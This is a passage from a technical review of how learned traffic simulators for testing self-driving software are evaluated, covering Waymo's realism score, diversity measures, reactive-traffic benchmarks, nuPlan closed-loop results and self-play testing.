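| Change in turning speed | Movement | 0.05 | 0.6557 | 0.0328 |
| Distance to nearest road user | Interaction | 0.10 | 0.3877 | 0.0388 |
| Collision (yes or no) | Interaction | 0.25 | 0.9693 | 0.2423 |
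| Time to collision | Interaction | 0.10 | 0.8290 | 0.0829 |
| Distance to road edge | Map | 0.05 | 0.6757 | 0.0338 |
| Off the road (yes or no) | Map | 0.25 | 0.9501 | 0.2375 |
| Running a red light (yes or no) | Map | 0.05 | 0.9809 | 0.0490 |

Collisions and off-road driving supply 61% of SMART's score. A model can therefore score well overall while reproducing speeds and gaps poorly.

An example with invented numbers shows how the benchmark scores one feature, the speed of a single car. The 32 rollouts of 80 steps contain 2,560 simulated speeds for this car. Suppose 60% of them lie between 10 and 12 m/s, 30% between 8 and 10 m/s, and 10% between 12 and 14 m/s. The recorded car drove at 10 to 12 m/s for 40 of its 80 steps and at 8 to 10 m/s for the other 40. Each recorded step gets the share of simulated speeds in its interval, which is 0.6 for the faster steps and 0.3 for the slower ones.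 The car's speed score is the geometric mean of these 80 values, √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.42.

Suppose the real driver slowed to 3 m/s for four of the 80 steps, with the other 76 divided equally as before, and no rollout contains such a speed. To avoid a probability of zero, Montali and colleagues add 0.1 to the count in every interval. With ten intervals, the empty one gets 0.1/2,561, or about 0.00004, and the car's result falls to 0.27. If the car had slowed in one of the 32 rollouts as the real driver did, the result would be 0.32. A simulator can therefore score higher by producing rare behaviour, but only if the same behaviour is in the recording.

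In the first case, even 32 exact copies of the recording would get only 0.5, because half of the speeds would lie in each interval. Montali and colleagues had the program pool the speeds from all time steps, ignoring when each one occurred, so that a simulated driver need not brake at exactly the same moment as the real one. Exact copies still get the best possible score for that car, and they scored 0.722 overall under the 2023 version. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* repeated the test on scenes with no recorded collisions or off-road driving, and gave those two features half of the weight, as the benchmark does now. Copies of the recording scored 0.820 and random movement scored 0.454, so the usable part of the scale is much narrower than 0 to 1.

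The collision feature records only whether a road user hit anything during a rollout, and the off-road feature records only whether one left the road. Cornelisse inserted artificial collisions into copies of the recording to test the effect on the score. One collision in each of the 32 rollouts lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every step of a single rollout made almost no difference.

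These two features also depend on the quality of the labels. In 5,000 random training scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. A driver who copied the recording but never collided or left the road would score 0.72 on such scenes, which would be close to last on the 2025 leaderboard, although the leaderboard uses different scenes. SMART's off-road score of 0.95 suggests that learned models reproduce most of the off-road labels, probably because a car that starts beyond the mapped edge of the road tends to stay there. Making simulated drivers careful and getting a high score are therefore somewhat different aims.

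### Where the scores stand

Scores from different years are not comparable. SMART scored 0.7511 under the 2024 rules, and a slightly smaller version of the model scored 0.7814 under the 2025 rules. Most of that rise probably comes from the change in scoring.

The best evidence on rule-based traffic uses the 2024 version of the benchmark. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, wrote a program that converts Waymo's maps and starting positions into the format of SUMO, the rule-based simulator. Each simulated driver gets random values for reaction time, preferred gap and similar traits, so the 32 rollouts differ. SUMO scored 0.653. Among the learned models compared, SMART scored highest, followed by BehaviorGPT at 0.747, and TrafficBots v1.5 scored lowest at 0.699. SUMO trailed SMART by roughly 0.1 in each of the three groups of features.

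Liang points out that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART has 8 million. The percentage overstates how close SUMO comes to SMART, because even random movement scores far above zero. But the comparison also measures how well a Waymo scene fits into SUMO's road format, which has no driveways or car parks. Liang's program keeps vehicles there stationary or moves them at their last recorded speed and rate of turn. It also has to guess each driver's route, because the recording does not state it. This probably explains much of the gap in distance from the recorded path, where SUMO's closest rollout was 5.8 metres away on average and SMART's was 1.5 metres.

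The table gives results under the 2025 version of the benchmark, reported by Pei and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues' Flow-ERD has the highest score.

| Model | Realism score (2025) | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7814 | Predicts the next motion token |
| UniMM | 0.7829 | Chooses among several predicted paths |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | SMART, fine-tuned on rollouts kept close to the recording |
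| RoaD | 0.7847 | SMART, fine-tuned on whichever of its rollouts came closest to the recording |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | Token model with a more even vocabulary |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | SMART, fine-tuned with the realism score as reward |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | SMART, fine-tuned alternately on the recording and on the realism score |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | SMART, fine-tuned by adversarial imitation |
| Flow-ERD | 0.7878 | Generates continuous motion from noise, then learns from its own rollouts |

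According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Hwang and colleagues report first place for Flow-ERD in a paper that a journal accepted in October 2026. SUMO has no published score under the 2025 version, so its score of 0.653 cannot be compared with these figures.

The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by only 0.0064, and small training choices can matter almost as much as the method. When Pei and colleagues raised SMART-R1's threshold for a successful rollout from 0.77 to 0.78, the model's score on a sample of validation scenes fell by 0.0013, which is more than most of the gaps between adjacent scores in the table.

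Models with similar scores also differ greatly in design. In *UniMM*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that token models and models that predict continuous paths are both mixture models, which assign a probability to each of several possible motions. They built versions of both kinds, and all of them scored among the best at the time. They found that training a model on histories it had generated itself was crucial for realism, which fits the earlier account of covariate shift.

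Some entries, such as SMART-R1, are trained directly on the benchmark score. SMART-R1 scored 0.0044 higher than plain SMART, and the largest single improvement, about 0.0013 after weighting, was in the off-road feature. Having fewer cars leave the road without cause is a real improvement. But a model trained on the score can also learn the score's quirks, including its label errors, so its gain is weaker evidence of realism than the same gain by a model that wasn't trained on the score.

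A simulator with a low score can still be useful. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) present a model that lets a tester make a simulated driver more cautious or change how fast it drives. It scored 0.7145 on the 2025 metric, even after they selected the best of 128 candidates. It did worst on collisions and off-road driving. By the end of eight seconds, about a third of its road users were off the road, compared with about 17% in the recordings. A tester who needs a particular kind of driver may accept these weaknesses in exchange for control, which the benchmark does not measure.

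### Simulations of a minute

Eight seconds is long enough for a turn but too short for many tests of driving software, and errors have little time to build up. Liang therefore ran three simulators for 60 seconds and counted collisions and departures from the road. These scenes have no recordings of that length, so the comparison measures stability, not resemblance to real traffic.

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
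|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |
| SMART | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long periods than representative learned simulators. The figures support this for TrafficBots, but only partly for SMART, which left the road almost three times as often as SUMO but collided slightly less often. The two learned models differ far more from each other than SMART does from SUMO. This suggests that long-run instability, at least over one minute, is a problem with some learned models more than with learned models in general.

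SMART still made mistakes that a rule would have prevented. In one scene, after about 50 seconds, its left-turning cars failed to give way to oncoming traffic and several vehicles collided in the middle of the junction. In a scene with TrafficBots, a driver ignored a stop sign and another car wandered off the road and stayed there. SUMO's right-of-way rules and lane network prevent most such errors, but they also exclude much real behaviour. Liang lists jaywalking, cyclists riding against the traffic, three-point turns and drivers who edge forward in a queue. SUMO's error rates are low partly because it leaves out such behaviour.

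### One recorded future per scene

Waymo has only one recorded continuation of each starting scene. Suppose half of the drivers at a junction turn and half go straight. If the recorded driver went straight, a model that simulates a turn in half of its rollouts loses points in that scene, even though it matches the real proportions.

Having only one recording per scene need not matter over a whole dataset, because other recordings will show drivers turning. The behaviour-cloning loss also has one recording per scene, but it still favours the correct proportions of turning and going straight because it averages the logarithms of probabilities. The realism score uses logarithms within a scene but averages the likelihoods themselves across scenes, which favours the most common behaviour. If a feature separated turning from going straight perfectly, the score would work like the earlier reward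 for matching the recording, and a model would do best by never turning. The real effect is weaker, partly because the two paths are identical until the junction.

Varied rollouts can raise the score. Montali and colleagues compared repeating a motion-forecasting model's most probable future 32 times with sampling different futures from the same model, and the varied rollouts scored 11% better. Several futures are possible in each scene, but Waymo recorded only one, so varied rollouts are more likely to include it. This benefit shrinks as the model predicts the recorded future more accurately. The highest score goes to 32 identical copies of the recording, which have no within-scene diversity.

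Several entrants in the 2023 competition made their simulated traffic less varied by discarding futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this removes rare events from the distribution, because some real drivers are distracted and a poor driving program should crash into some of them. If the tested car caused the discarded collisions, removing them also makes its driving program look safer than it is.

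The benchmark does not require models to simulate another source of surprise, road users who enter the scene after the first second, such as a car emerging from behind a parked lorry. Montali and colleagues left these out to keep the task manageable and planned to add them later.

### Measuring variety separately

If a realism score cannot distinguish a model that has found the recorded future from one that has found several plausible futures, variety needs its own measure. Hwang and colleagues propose Cross-Pair Diversity, which compares rollouts only with one another and makes no use of the recorded continuation. For two rollouts τ and τ′ of the same scene, it first calculates a distance:

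d(τ, τ′) = √( Σ_c D_c² / σ_c² )

The sum covers the three types of road user: vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. D_c² is the squared distance between a road user's positions in the two rollouts, averaged over time and over all road users of type *c*. The constant σ_c is a typical scale for that type, which keeps fast-moving cars from dominating the sum. Cross-Pair Diversity is the average of *d* over all pairs of rollouts and all scenes. With 32 rollouts there are 496 pairs.

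The diversity measure is the average distance between pairs of rollouts, regardless of why they differ. Suppose a car goes straight in 30 rollouts and turns in two, and the distance between the two paths is 1. Of the 496 pairs, 60 combine a turn with a straight path, so the average is 60/496, or 0.12. A car that never turns but varies its speed enough to give an average distance of 0.12 has the same diversity, although the turn is usually more informative for testing driving software.

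Hwang and colleagues applied the measure to 4% of Waymo's validation scenes, using the 2025 version of the realism score. CAT-K, RoaD, RLFTSim and DecompGAIL were among the methods they included, and all four fine-tune SMART. CAT-K repeatedly picks, from the model's most probable tokens, the one that leads closest to the recorded path, and trains on the result. DecompGAIL uses a network to distinguish simulated driving from recorded driving, and this network evaluates a road user's relation to the map separately from its relation to its neighbours.

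| Model | Realism score | Cross-Pair Diversity | Change in diversity from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.1655 | |
| SMART + CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.1491 | −10% |
| SMART + RoaD | 0.7847 | 0.1585 | −4% |
| SMART + RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 0.1510 | −9% |
| SMART + DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 0.1420 | −14% |
| Flow-ERD before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.1858 | |
| The same + RoaD | 0.7856 | 0.1639 | −12% |
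| Flow-ERD, no entropy reward | 0.7876 | 0.1684 | −9% |
| Flow-ERD, with entropy reward | 0.7869 | 0.1828 | −2% |

All four methods made SMART more realistic by the benchmark's measure but less varied. The leaderboard shows only the gains in realism. RoaD improved realism more than CAT-K did and reduced variety less than half as much, so a larger gain in realism does not always mean a larger loss of variety. RoaD reduced variety much more when Hwang and colleagues applied it to their own model, which was more varied to begin with.

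It is harder to say whether the lost diversity was worth having. Drift also raises measured diversity, so some of the fall from 0.1655 must reflect errors that fine-tuning removed. Hwang and colleagues' experiments show that errors can easily raise the figure. Flow-ERD normally lets pedestrians step sideways but limits vehicles and cyclists to movements that wheels allow. When they removed this limit, so that cars could slide sideways, diversity rose from 0.1858 to 0.2046, the highest in the study, while the realism score fell from 0.7836 to 0.7823.

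Hwang and colleagues deal with this problem in two ways. First, they compare models of nearly equal realism. TrajTok and the version of Flow-ERD before fine-tuning differ by only 0.0001 in realism, but Flow-ERD is 17% more diverse. Second, they varied how freely each model samples, for instance by changing the number *k* of tokens in top-*k* sampling. No setting they tried gave the rival models Flow-ERD's combination of realism and diversity, so its advantage is probably not due to a poor choice of settings for the rivals. Some of the extra diversity could still come from errors, because the realism score does not detect all of them, such as errors in timing.

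The other is a validity-gated version of the measure, which sets to zero the contribution of any vehicle that collides during a rollout, leaves the road or enters it from outside. Pedestrians and cyclists are exempt because they often move in close groups and away from the road. Gating can only lower measured diversity. As Hwang and colleagues strengthened Flow-ERD's entropy reward in steps, ordinary diversity rose by 0.0202 and gated diversity by 0.0189, so about 94% of the added diversity came from vehicles that passed the check. Whenever the entropy reward was used, Flow-ERD's gated diversity was between 0.167 and 0.180, higher than SMART's ungated diversity of 0.1655.

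That is good evidence that crashes and off-road driving do not explain Flow-ERD's lead. However, the gate does not catch a car that stops for no reason, runs a red light or drifts into the wrong lane. Hwang and colleagues also do not report gated figures for the four methods built on SMART. Those figures would help show how much of the lost diversity was valid behaviour and how much was collisions and off-road driving.

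### Different manoeuvres, or the same one at different speeds

Hwang and colleagues tested whether the extra spread includes different manoeuvres by generating 64 rollouts for each of 1,048 validation scenes and sorting the tested car's paths into types, such as going straight on, turning left or making a U-turn. They calculated the entropy of the types in each scene, which is zero if all 64 paths are the same type and about 0.2 nats if 95% go straight on and 5% turn. Average entropy rose steadily as they strengthened the entropy reward, so the reward increases variety in manoeuvres as well as in speed.

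Lu and colleagues illustrate the differences in variety with a single scene. SMART sent the tested car straight on in almost every rollout. Flow-ERD without the entropy reward produced more variation within the same types of manoeuvre, and with the reward it also produced occasional U-turns. This one chosen scene shows what low diversity can look like, but not how often SMART behaves this way. Lu and colleagues also make the general point that models which generate motion step by step can lose variety to dominant patterns. The entropy figures cover many more scenes, but only for the tested car, and a U-turn counts as variety whether or not any driver would make one there.

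The entropy reward lowered the realism score by only 0.0007 at the setting in the table. Hwang and colleagues still submitted the version without it, because the leaderboard ranks realism and not diversity. The model that took first place was therefore the less varied of the two, and other developers have the same incentive to favor realism over variety.

A simulator can also add variety while it generates rollouts, without being retrained. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) generates several rollouts together and steers them away from one another. It gives less weight to rollouts with collisions, impossible movements or off-road driving, so that variety does not come from these errors. This weighting guards against the same errors as Hwang and colleagues' gate, but during generation rather than measurement.

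The diversity results come from one team, which designed both the measure, Cross-Pair Diversity, and the model that does best on it, Flow-ERD. The measure is simple enough for others to check and does not favour Flow-ERD in any obvious way, but no outside group has yet published a comparison using it. The results of such a comparison would still depend on the scenes used. Every result in the table comes from the Waymo data, which also supplied the training examples. Cross-Pair Diversity needs no recorded future, so researchers could calculate it for starting scenes from any city, but they could not tell from a high value which real behaviours were missing. Montali and colleagues thought the Waymo dataset had too few examples of rare driving situations, and suggested adding more recorded near misses and artificially difficult starting scenes to the evaluation.

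## What happens when the tested car departs from the recording

A tested car rarely follows the recorded path for long. If it accelerates by 0.5 m/s² more than the recorded driver did, it is 16 metres further along after eight seconds and may reach a junction before a crossing car instead of after it. From then on, the recording no longer shows how the other drivers would have behaved, so the simulator has to supply their responses. The Waymo realism score does not measure these responses, even though they affect the test's results. Traffic that is too accommodating hides faults in the driving software, while failures caused by traffic that doesn't react can be mistaken for faults in the software.

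### Reactions to an unrecorded path

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests reactions separately from realism. It has 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, each with one second of history and eight seconds of simulation. The tested car drives a fixed path that differs from the recorded one, and the traffic model moves up to 63 other road users. The model receives the tested car's position only as the scene unfolds. A model that controls every vehicle also controls the tested car, so its prediction for that car always comes true and it can arrange all the paths to avoid collisions.

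The new paths had to differ clearly from the log, force other drivers to respond, and be physically drivable. Drawing thousands of them by hand would have taken too long, so Zhang and colleagues used a four-step process:

1. They selected scenes in which the recording car had other vehicles nearby, judged by their number, distance and time to collision.
2. They ran Diffusion Planner, a driving program that generates paths from noise, 16 times in each scene. They withheld its navigation route and increased the randomness of its sampling so that it would propose different turns and lanes.
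3. A filter discarded paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, required impossible motion, involved too little interaction, or ran into a stationary or slow vehicle.
4. People checked the remaining paths, including whether other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision. They kept one path per scene and dropped any scene with no valid path.

In 937 scenes the deviation is longitudinal, meaning the tested car takes roughly the recorded route but speeds up, slows down or stops. In 900 it is lateral, such as a lane change or a different merging point. In the other 799 it is directional, such as a turn where the recorded driver went straight.

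These paths do require other traffic to respond. When traffic was replayed from the log, it collided with the tested car in 83% of scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98% of scenes.

The main measure is the average number of simulated vehicles per scene that are at fault in a collision with the tested car. A vehicle is at fault if, for example, its front bumper hits the tested car, but not if it was standing still or the tested car came from behind. For comparison, the table also gives this count and the average distance from the recorded paths when the same model controls every vehicle. CTG and VBD are diffusion models, MTR was designed for motion forecasting, and the last three are token models.

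| Traffic | At-fault collisions per scene, tested car on new path | At-fault collisions per scene, model controls every vehicle | Distance from recorded paths (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | | |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.2527 | 1.94 |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.0819 | 1.16 |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.0781 | 2.55 |
| CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.0095 | 0.80 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.0125 | 0.80 |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.0099 | 0.83 |

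Every learned model did better than replay, and the best four avoided about 85% of its collisions. But SMART had 11 times as many collisions as when it controlled every vehicle. That increase overstates the effect of taking the tested car out of SMART's control, because the car also followed a path that Zhang and colleagues had chosen to cause a conflict. The result still shows that a model with almost no collisions in joint simulation can have many in a test.

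### Why more realistic models did not react better

MTR deviated more from the recorded paths than CTG did and reproduced speeds and accelerations less well, but it caused less than a quarter as many collisions. CAT-K, the fine-tuned version of SMART, stayed slightly closer to the recorded paths than SMART itself but reacted no better.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to imitation: the models learned from scenes in which every car drove as recorded, so a tested car that departs from the log puts them in situations unlike their training data (covariate shift). In one scene, the tested car joins a main road earlier than it did in the log. With CTG, the car behind stayed close to its recorded motion and hit the tested car. With CAT-K, it braked too little and also collided, while with TrajTok it braked in time. A model can probably fit much of the log without learning to respond to other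 drivers, because a car's motion in one second largely predicts its motion in the next.

However, realism and reactions are somewhat related, since the three models closest to the recorded paths also had the fewest collisions. The evidence that realism is a poor guide to reactions comes mainly from the contrast between MTR and CTG, and from the three token models, whose reactions did not differ meaningfully.

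How quickly a simulated car reacts also depends on how often its model replans. A model can predict several steps at once and carry them all out before it uses updated positions. If it replans every two seconds, a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s can cover 30 metres before it responds to a car that has just pulled out. Zhang and colleagues used half-second intervals for their main results and found that replanning more than once a second generally improved reactions. The shortest intervals did not help every model, because frequent replanning can also let errors accumulate.

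Earlier research found that models were more realistic on the Waymo benchmark when they replanned less than once every two seconds. A model that controls every vehicle has nothing unexpected to respond to, so frequent replanning mostly adds error. Waymo's rules don't allow intervals that long, but a developer who tunes replanning for realism alone could still make the traffic slower to react.

### What the collision count misses

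All the deviations come from Diffusion Planner, which was itself trained on nuPlan. Other software, especially faulty software, may depart from the recording in ways that Diffusion Planner never does. The tested car also keeps to its path whatever the other drivers do, so the benchmark has no situations in which both drivers adjust to each other.

Avoiding a collision does not prove that a simulated driver responded as a human would. Once the tested car departs from the recording, there is no record of what people would have done. Traffic that stopped whenever the tested car came near would have an almost perfect collision count, because stationary vehicles are never at fault, but it would also hide flaws in the driving software.

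Some of the avoided collisions may depend on implausible braking. Zhang and colleagues set 6 m/s² as the limit for feasible driving, and nearly 10% of the speed changes in SMART's traffic exceeded it, compared with 3% for TrajTok, almost none for VBD and 0.2% in log replay. They do not report how often these violations occurred while a vehicle was avoiding the tested car, so the violations may instead be minor artefacts of joining one motion token to the next.

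### The same driving program in replayed and rule-based traffic

Other experiments keep the driving program the same and change the traffic around it. Most use nuPlan's closed-loop score, which combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and is given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A scene scores zero if the tested car causes a collision or leaves the road.

Programs trained to imitate recorded drivers tend to do worse when IDM traffic replaces log replay, probably because replayed traffic moves exactly as it did in the recordings the programs learned from. *CaRL* (2025) reports that such programs scored 85 to 90 with replay on Val14, a standard set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes, but had difficulty with IDM traffic. The paper's own program, also called CaRL, was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and scored 91.3 with replay and 90.6 with IDM traffic.

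A lower score does not necessarily mean worse driving. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the tested car repeat the recorded human drive on Val14. The car scored 96 when the other vehicles were also replayed, but only 82 when IDM controlled them. The human had driven safely on the real road. The score fell because the IDM vehicles moved differently from the real ones and the replayed car could not adjust to them.

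Canevaro and colleagues also tested five programs on 1,182 scenes from cities outside nuPlan. PLUTO, an imitation program with a rule-based layer, scored 37 with replay and 63 with IDM traffic, which moved it from fourth place to second. CaRL's score fell from 73 to 70. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the IDM vehicles left PLUTO more room than the real drivers had, which would partly explain its higher score.

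*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of false faults. It examines the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed, a rule-based program that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, scored below 60.

| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Tested car started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
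| An object suddenly appeared in front of it | 7 |
| IDM vehicles drove unsafely, for instance through a red light | 8 |
| Collision with a pedestrian repeating recorded movements | 6 |
| Collision with an IDM vehicle that ignored the merging lane | 4 |
| Basic error by PDM-Closed, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |

The simulation was at least partly responsible in about three quarters of these scenes. They make up less than 5% of the set, but a developer looking for faults would start with them.

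Departing from the recorded path can also hide a fault in the tested car. Canevaro and colleagues point out that the tested car may drive into an area that was a blind spot for the recording car. Road users who were there are missing from the log, so the simulator shows an empty road, and driving into it looks safe. The researchers' own scenes come from drone recordings, which avoid this problem because the camera looks down from above.

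### Learned traffic in nuPlan

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with SMART, which they had trained on 150,000 nuPlan scenes, and tested 13 driving programs. On Val14, 12 programs lost between 2 and 8 points, and the score of the thirteenth, a simple IDM-based program, did not change. Imitation programs lost 5.2 points on average, hybrids of learning and rules lost 3.3, and rule-based programs lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 scenes selected because PDM-Closed did badly in them, imitation programs lost less (2.8 points) than hybrids (4.8) or rule-based programs (4.5).

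Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic inflates scores because it leaves large gaps and gives way early. They also conclude that it distorts rankings, but their overall results show few changes in order. On Val14, ignoring ties, only two programs near the bottom swapped places. On Test14-hard, two pairs of adjacently ranked programs swapped places, and CaRL remained well ahead of PDM-Closed.

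Scores changed more in particular situations than on average. The IDM program lost 16 points in scenes with several vehicles close by, but gained 9 in lane changes and 12 in pick-up and drop-off zones. When both the tested car and the traffic follow the IDM, neither responds to the other until they share a lane, which can lead to collisions. SMART prevents some of these collisions because it takes all nearby vehicles into account. Testing with IDM traffic had therefore hidden some of the program's weaknesses and made it appear to have others that it did not have.

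*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also replaced the IDM with learned traffic but obtained a different result. It used a diffusion model to move only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, ranked by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. The other vehicles repeated their recorded motion. The table compares the two studies on Test14-hard.

| Driving program | IDM traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | SMART traffic | IDM traffic (Peng and colleagues) | Diffusion traffic with partial replay |
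|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two studies' results differ by only about a point when the traffic follows the IDM, so the disagreement must come mainly from the learned traffic. In Peng and colleagues' simulator, Diffusion Planner went from 6 points behind PDM-Closed to 8 points ahead. On Test14-random, an easier set of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 2.

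Peng and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned programs. Their traffic may also have favored programs that imitate the log by staying close to the log itself. The human drive scored 86 in their traffic and only 64 in SMART's, so their traffic probably stayed much closer to the log, as one would expect with many vehicles on replay. The use of diffusion in both the traffic model and Diffusion Planner is a less likely cause, because PlanTF does not use diffusion and gained even more.

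Traffic that stays close to the log is realistic as long as the tested car behaves much like the recorded driver, but not when the car does something that real drivers would respond to. Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART always choose its most probable token to make results repeatable, but this means a driver who would give way 60% of the time gives way every time. The two teams' experiments show that the choice of learned traffic can reverse a ranking, but not which ranking is right, because neither team had recordings of how people respond when a car departs from the log.

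### Hand-designed interactions

Ordinary nuPlan scenes require little interaction. The planner PDM-Closed, for example, scored 92 on the Val14 benchmark even though it cannot change lanes. Hallgarten and colleagues therefore designed interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenes with construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked vehicles and compulsory lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The lane-change scenes use two versions of the IDM to control the other cars. The conservative version brakes as soon as the tested car starts to enter its lane, while the assertive version reacts only once the tested car has fully merged. Some scenes include both versions.

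PDM-Closed fell to 42 on interPlan, which was still the best score among the established programs. GameFormer, a learned program, fell from 75 to 11. These drops do not isolate the effect of traffic behaviour, because the obstacles and routes also changed. In the lane-change tests, PDM-Closed scored 62 without once reaching the required lane, because the score still rewarded safe and comfortable driving.

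A program that combined the IDM with a lane-changing rule reached the required lane in 52% of cases but collided in 20%. It did well among conservative drivers, but in some other scenes it moved in front of a vehicle approaching from behind, wrongly assuming that the vehicle would brake. A tester who used only conservative traffic would have missed this fault. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), which uses a larger interPlan set of 335 scenes, also warns that IDM reactions can be unnatural.

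Hagedorn and colleagues also ran the 30 lane-change scenes with SMART traffic instead of IDM traffic. In light traffic, CaRL's score rose from 63 to 69 and PDM-Closed's from 61 to 62. In heavy traffic, the ranking changed completely. PlanTF and the hybrid program DTPP had led with 74 and 73 among IDM vehicles, but fell to 42 and 24 among SMART vehicles. The simple IDM program came first among SMART vehicles with 53, mostly by staying in its lane.

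Each traffic level has only ten scenes, so a single collision can move a score by up to ten points. DTPP's 49-point drop is too large for one or two scenes to explain. But the drop may not be entirely due to flaws in DTPP, since Hagedorn and colleagues note that a safe lane change was often impossible in heavy SMART traffic. SMART also had to drive in scenes unlike its training data, because the extra vehicles were placed by a rule.

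### Programs trained by self-play

A driving program can adapt to the particular traffic it trains in. CaRL learned to drive among IDM vehicles, and its score in the heavy lane-change scenes fell from 66 to 29 when SMART controlled the other vehicles instead. This is especially a concern with self-play, where copies of one policy drive among one another and learn from rewards, because every other driver behaves like the program itself.

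*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with BehaviorBench, which places five driving programs in eight kinds of traffic. These are replay, IDM, SMART, the self-play policy, aggressive drivers, normal drivers, cautious drivers, and a mixture of the last three. A single network produces the three driving styles, depending on how much weight its reward gives to speed, safety and comfort. The benchmark uses 1,000 highly interactive scenes and 1,000 random ones from the Waymo data. A program scores zero in any scene where it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination.

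| Traffic | Self-play program's at-fault collisions, interactive scenes | Self-play program's score, random scenes | PDM-Closed's score, random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play program | 0.5% | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| IDM | 4.0% | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| SMART | 4.6% | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Normal | 5.0% | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 52.3 | 47.7 |
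| Mixture | 5.0% | 55.4 | 51.6 |

The self-play program caused a collision in one of every 200 interactive scenes when it drove among copies of itself. It caused collisions eight times as often among IDM vehicles, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. A developer who tested it only against its own copies would have concluded that it almost never caused collisions.

The 21% collision rate with replay probably overstates the danger. The scoring rule excludes most collisions in which another car hits the tested car from behind, but it counts those in which the tested car drives into a replayed vehicle whose driver would have braked in real traffic. Some of the counted collisions may reflect real faults in the driving program, since a program that relies on others to give way will sometimes meet a driver who does not. The replay result cannot distinguish these from collisions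 that happen only because replayed vehicles do not react.

In the random scenes, the ranking of the two programs also depended on the traffic. PDM-Closed led in the first four kinds of traffic and the self-play program in the other four, by margins of about 2 to 6 points. The smallest margins are close to the variation between training runs. In the interactive scenes, the self-play program beat PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic. The scenes have no working traffic lights or stop signs, so they are a poor guide to behaviour at many real junctions.

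Cautious traffic was sometimes harder for the tested car. When SMART drove that car in the interactive scenes, it caused collisions in 4% of scenes if the other vehicles were also driven by SMART, but in 36% if they were cautious. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART had not learned to deal with drivers who yield so much. In one scene, a cautious driver waited at the entrance to a junction for the entire simulation, although the recorded driver had crossed at once. Some of these collisions may therefore be false faults caused by unusually hesitant traffic.

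Distelzweig and colleagues also measured the realism of each kind of traffic with the 2024 version of Waymo's score. Aggressive and cautious traffic both scored 0.68 for realism in the interactive scenes, but the planner PDM-Closed scored 20.8 among the aggressive drivers and only 8.4 among the cautious ones, who often blocked its way.

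## Tests in cities and datasets the models were not trained on

Nearly all the results so far come from models tested on new scenes from the dataset they were trained on. A held-out Waymo scene may show an unfamiliar junction, but it has the same cities, sensors and labelling software behind it as the training scenes. Zero-shot transfer, in which a model is tested in another city or on another dataset without further training, is a more direct test of what one dataset leaves out.

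The published tests cover different kinds of system, and a result for one may not hold for another. A traffic model that does badly in a new city exposes the tested car to unrealistic drivers there. If a driving algorithm does badly, the cause may be its training data, its reward or its rules. One study looks only at a learned representation, a network's internal summary of a scene, which can change without affecting driving.

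A model may also score low in a new city only because the scenes there are harder. The most informative studies therefore compare it with a model trained on data from that city.

### What a move costs

Researchers first saw this problem in motion forecasting. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites UniTraj, a 2024 comparison of forecasting models, as evidence that even leading models trained on large datasets perform poorly in new cities. Forecasting is open-loop, though, so errors cannot build up as they do in a simulation.

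Wang and colleagues measured the loss in closed loop. They trained one driving policy by behaviour cloning on 3,200 nuPlan scenes from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore, then ran both in both cities. Each policy controlled every moving vehicle in the scene, so it also served as a traffic model. A vehicle succeeded if it came within two metres of its goal in nine seconds.

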